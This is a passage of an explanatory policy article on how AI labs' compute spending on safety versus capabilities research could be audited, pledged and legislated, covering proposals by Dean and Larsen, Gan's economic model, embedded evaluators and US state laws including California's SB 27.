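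The lab then converts the compute on its different chips into a common unit. AI and human reviewers sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. The lab also estimates how much compute was idle, for example because the chips were spares or had just arrived.

Next, the lab publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with its method, its conversion rates and an estimate of the error. It also describes about 30 projects that it did not class as capabilities work, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used. If a tenth of that compute went to capabilities, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project about 96% of the time. If only 2% did, the chance would be about 45%. Someone would still have to recognise from the description that the project was mislabelled.

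Dean and Larsen want labs to publish the figures where false reporting carries penalties. They suggest starting with the safety framework that California law already requires, then moving to financial disclosures or a regulation with serious penalties. They expect a chief executive and board to check the figures much more carefully if they might otherwise mislead the public unknowingly.

Finally, an outside auditor checks the report. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) makes the general point that self-reporting doesn't replace external oversight. Lifland's *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026) says the auditor must confirm that the chips it can see did what the lab claims, and make sure the lab isn't using chips that the auditor can't see.

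### Loopholes and the 6% error

Dean and Larsen argue that this basic version isn't robust enough, because a slowdown would give labs a strong reason to cheat. They especially worry that labs will do research on another company's computers or misclassify capabilities work, for instance by passing off a method for training stronger models as safety research. Either could happen without a deliberate lie, because a team under pressure to meet a target can easily persuade itself that a borderline project qualifies. Dean and Larsen recommend that labs explicitly deny both practices in each report. Even then, executives could lie, or staff could hide work from them.

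Dean and Larsen estimate that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6% (unrelated to Anthropic's 6% safety share), even if labs were trying hard to get around the rules. If that means six percentage points of a lab's total compute, such an audit could support a large safety pledge much better than a small one. An auditor could easily tell a lab that spends 64% of its compute on capabilities from one that spends 20%. But in Dean and Larsen's hypothetical disclosure, research with minimal effect on capabilities gets only 4% of compute, so the true figure could be zero.

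A limit on capabilities research also wouldn't guarantee much more safety research. In Dean and Larsen's second invented disclosure, capabilities research falls from 64% of compute to 19%, customers' share rises from 19% to 51%, and the category that includes safety research rises from 4% to 11%. Most of the freed compute serves customers, so a lab that wanted to promise more safety research would need to set a separate minimum for it.

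### Why the definition overcounts capabilities

The audit needs a definition of capabilities work. Westover and Sheffield set three conditions for such a definition: restricting the work it covers should substantially slow AI progress, this should hold even if companies adjust or reframe their projects to avoid the label, and reasonable experts should largely agree on how to apply the definition.

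Counting everything a lab does as capabilities work would meet all three conditions. Westover and Sheffield still prefer a narrower definition that exempts some narrow safety work and product development. This lets labs use the rest of their compute to improve safety. It also lets them keep serving the public, which spreads power and information about what the models can do.

In doubtful cases, they would rather overcount capabilities work than undercount it. Suppose a lab may use only 20% of its compute on capabilities. If the auditor wrongly counts a harmless safety experiment toward that limit, the lab loses a little safety research. But if the auditor wrongly exempts a method for training stronger models, the lab can expand that work as much as it likes, and has a strong incentive to do so.

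Excluding doubtful projects from the safety total makes a spending minimum harder to fake, but it could push labs toward worse research. A lab that was short of its target might pass over a technique that made models both safer and more useful, and instead fund a less valuable project that clearly counted as safety because no customer would want the result.

Westover and Sheffield also treat work that takes very little compute as negligible. That makes sense when the goal is to slow AI down, but a measure of safety work that did the same would miss research that needs few chips. A lab could report staff time separately to account for that research.

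### How large should the minimum be?

Gan cites a 2024 proposal by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and others that at least a third of AI research and development budgets should go to safety and ethical use. They wanted funding for safety to be comparable to funding for capabilities. The third is clearly a share of research and development budgets, but "ethical use" could cover almost any work on privacy or fairness. The figure also reflects a view about priorities rather than an estimate of what the research would cost.

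In November 2026, ptd, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, proposed a minimum share of compute for safety in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*. The minimum would take effect once models reached a set score on ECI, Epoch AI's index of model capability, and would then rise.

The 25% comes from nuclear power. According to ptd, safety often makes up 20–30% of a nuclear plant's capital costs at the lower bound, so ptd took the midpoint. The 205 seems to come from comparing the damage done by nuclear accidents and AI attacks. By ptd's account, the worst nuclear accident did about $700 billion of damage, and the most damaging AI attack so far, the 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, did roughly $3–6 billion. The strongest public model at the time scored 169. If danger doubles with every five points, going from $4.5 billion, the midpoint for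 the Binance hack, to $700 billion takes about 7.3 doublings, or 36 points, which gives 205.

The result depends almost entirely on the doubling assumption, which ptd admits is heavily simplified and inaccurate. The same calculation would give about 191 if danger doubled every three points and about 242 if it doubled every ten. The nuclear comparison is also loose, because much of a plant's safety spending goes to equipment that contains known kinds of accident, which is closer to a safeguard than to research on an unsolved problem.

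The trigger would also come very late. ptd cites an estimate that AI better than top human experts will arrive at about 210, and calls the proposal "obviously, not enough". But ptd thinks that labs or governments might actually agree to it and that it would set a precedent for stricter rules.

A pledge of a quarter of all compute could be a bigger commitment than a pledge of a third of research compute. If research takes 60% of a lab's compute, a third of research compute is 20% of the total. A minimum of 25% of the total would take up about 42% of research compute if the share used to serve customers stayed the same.

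A pledge that depends on capability also needs a measure that labs can't easily get around. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Labs would stop at agreed limits until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Such a pledge concerns what safety work has achieved, so it wouldn't need a spending figure. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, describes drawbacks to using loss as a limit. Pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to write code and solve science problems, so a lab could presumably make a model far more capable without crossing a limit.

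### Whose chips should safety get?

A minimum share doesn't settle who gives up the compute. Gan's economic model compares taking it from customers with taking it from capability research.

The model covers 18 months in which AI goes from automating coding to outperforming top experts. The lab starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers, and its total compute doubles every six months. A regulator tries to minimise the chance that people permanently lose control of AI. The regulator may not reduce services to customers over the 18 months by more than 11.5%, or delay any level of capability by more than a year, because a longer delay could let a rival overtake the lab.

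At any moment, the danger is (h + k·v)·e^(−S), where h is the risk of spending time at the current level of capability, k is the risk of each further advance, v is the speed of progress and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding up the danger over the whole period gives H, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed, that chance is 75%. Enough early knowledge to halve the danger throughout would reduce that chance to 50%.

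If the compute comes from customers, AI progresses on schedule and they get less service for a while. If it comes from capability research, progress slows and safety researchers have more time to learn before each new level. But the lab also spends longer at each dangerous level, and customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will eventually free up. In the baseline, taking a unit of compute from research reduces danger by 25% more than taking it from customers, but customers can also lose more.

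Gan's answer therefore depends on how many of the released chips could serve customers once capability research is finished. This table shows how much danger the regulator removes for each unit of service that customers lose:

| Can the released chips serve customers? | Taken from customers | Taken from capability research | Cheaper source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, all of them | 0.084 | 0.062 | Customers |
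| No, none of them | 0.084 | 0.111 | Capability research |

Taking the compute from customers is cheaper only when customers would end up with more than 63.5% of all compute.

In the baseline, customers can fund a steady safety share of 14.8%, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 58%. A schedule that puts more than a third of compute into safety at the start, then gradually returns to 5%, lowers the chance to 51% for the same loss of service. Early knowledge counts for more, so a pledge that lets a lab wait until the final year allows the spending to come when it does less to reduce the risk.

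These percentages aren't forecasts. Gan took the 75% from an example by the AI Futures Project, which also published Dean and Larsen's proposal. Gan also tried 25%, which the early schedule lowers to 14%. The choice between customers and research is the same in both cases, but it is much more sensitive to other assumptions. If capability research starts with more than 64% of compute, research becomes the cheaper source however many chips customers could use. Anthropic may already be above that level, since paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026.

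The value of extra service to customers also matters. Gan assumes that it grows with the square root of the compute they get. If it levels off much faster than that, research should give up compute in every case, and if it levels off more slowly, customers should. Gan chose this assumption as a way to value services and doesn't claim to have measured it.

One of Gan's results is encouraging for simple pledges. If a regulator fixes constant shares before knowing how well safety research works, catastrophe risk is at most 0.15 percentage points higher than under the best choice from the same set of options, with the same limit on lost services. But if safety work also advances capabilities, the difference could reach 5.9 points, so knowing whether it does is very valuable. Gan assumes that the regulator can observe and enforce how the lab uses its compute, which Dean and Larsen's audits are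 supposed to make possible.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Some outsiders already work inside the labs. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given employee-like access to six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators place in banks. It can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

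OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Under similar terms, a lab that considered its compute figures confidential could probably redact them.

Neither company appears to have asked these groups to audit how it divides its compute. People with employee-level access might still hear that a safety team can't get chips, much as OpenAI's own staff knew about the Superalignment team's shortage, and they would be freer than employees to report it. But six people talking to colleagues can't check a database of every job on a lab's chips. Companies can also end voluntary arrangements. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026)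 reports that Dario Amodei has proposed embedded evaluators, alongside testing and auditing, as a principle for legislation.

### What the law requires

Three US states have passed laws on frontier AI. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, both from 2026, describe their main duties:

| State | Takes effect | Main duties | Yearly independent audit |
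|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | No |
| New York (RAISE Act) | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois (SB 315) | January 2027 | Similar to the other two | From 2028 |

None of the three appears to require a lab to disclose how much money or compute it spends on safety. Anthropic summarises recent state laws as requiring companies to "describe their safety practices and share them publicly", and a lab can describe a practice without giving its cost. The whistleblower protections may help most in checking a spending pledge, because insiders revealed most of what is known about OpenAI's 20% pledge.

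A lab could also use these laws to make its pledge more credible by putting a minimum safety share in its published framework, as Dean and Larsen suggest for their disclosures. A false report would then carry more risk than one in a blog post. California's decisions about how to apply SB 53 will also matter outside the state, as Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify*.

On 7 December 2026, California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, which would require the largest AI developers to publish monthly reports on how they divide compute among risk mitigation, research and development, and serving customers, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. One of the bill's sponsors is Rob Bonta, the attorney general who negotiated California's conditions with OpenAI. From July 2027, the state's emergency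 services office could also set a minimum amount of compute for safety. The bill would cover several details that OpenAI left out of its 2023 pledge. The maximum penalty would be at least $1 million per violation per day.

A lab might meet the spending minimum without doing any more research on future systems. "Risk mitigation" could include the classifiers that run on customers' requests, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, describes the minimum as covering "safety and security".

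In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe more problems. They strongly support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors. Each developer could choose how to count its computing operations and which chips to assign to which work, so labs with many kinds of chip would have more room to improve their figures. Independent verification of the reports would not start until October 2028, 18 months after the bill's limit on research compute, and the regulator would have no power to audit in the meantime.

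Congress might block the bill before then. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that a bipartisan draft in Congress would override state laws on developing AI models for three years after it passed. If Congress passed it in 2027, California couldn't enforce such rules until 2030, well after the first independent checks were due.
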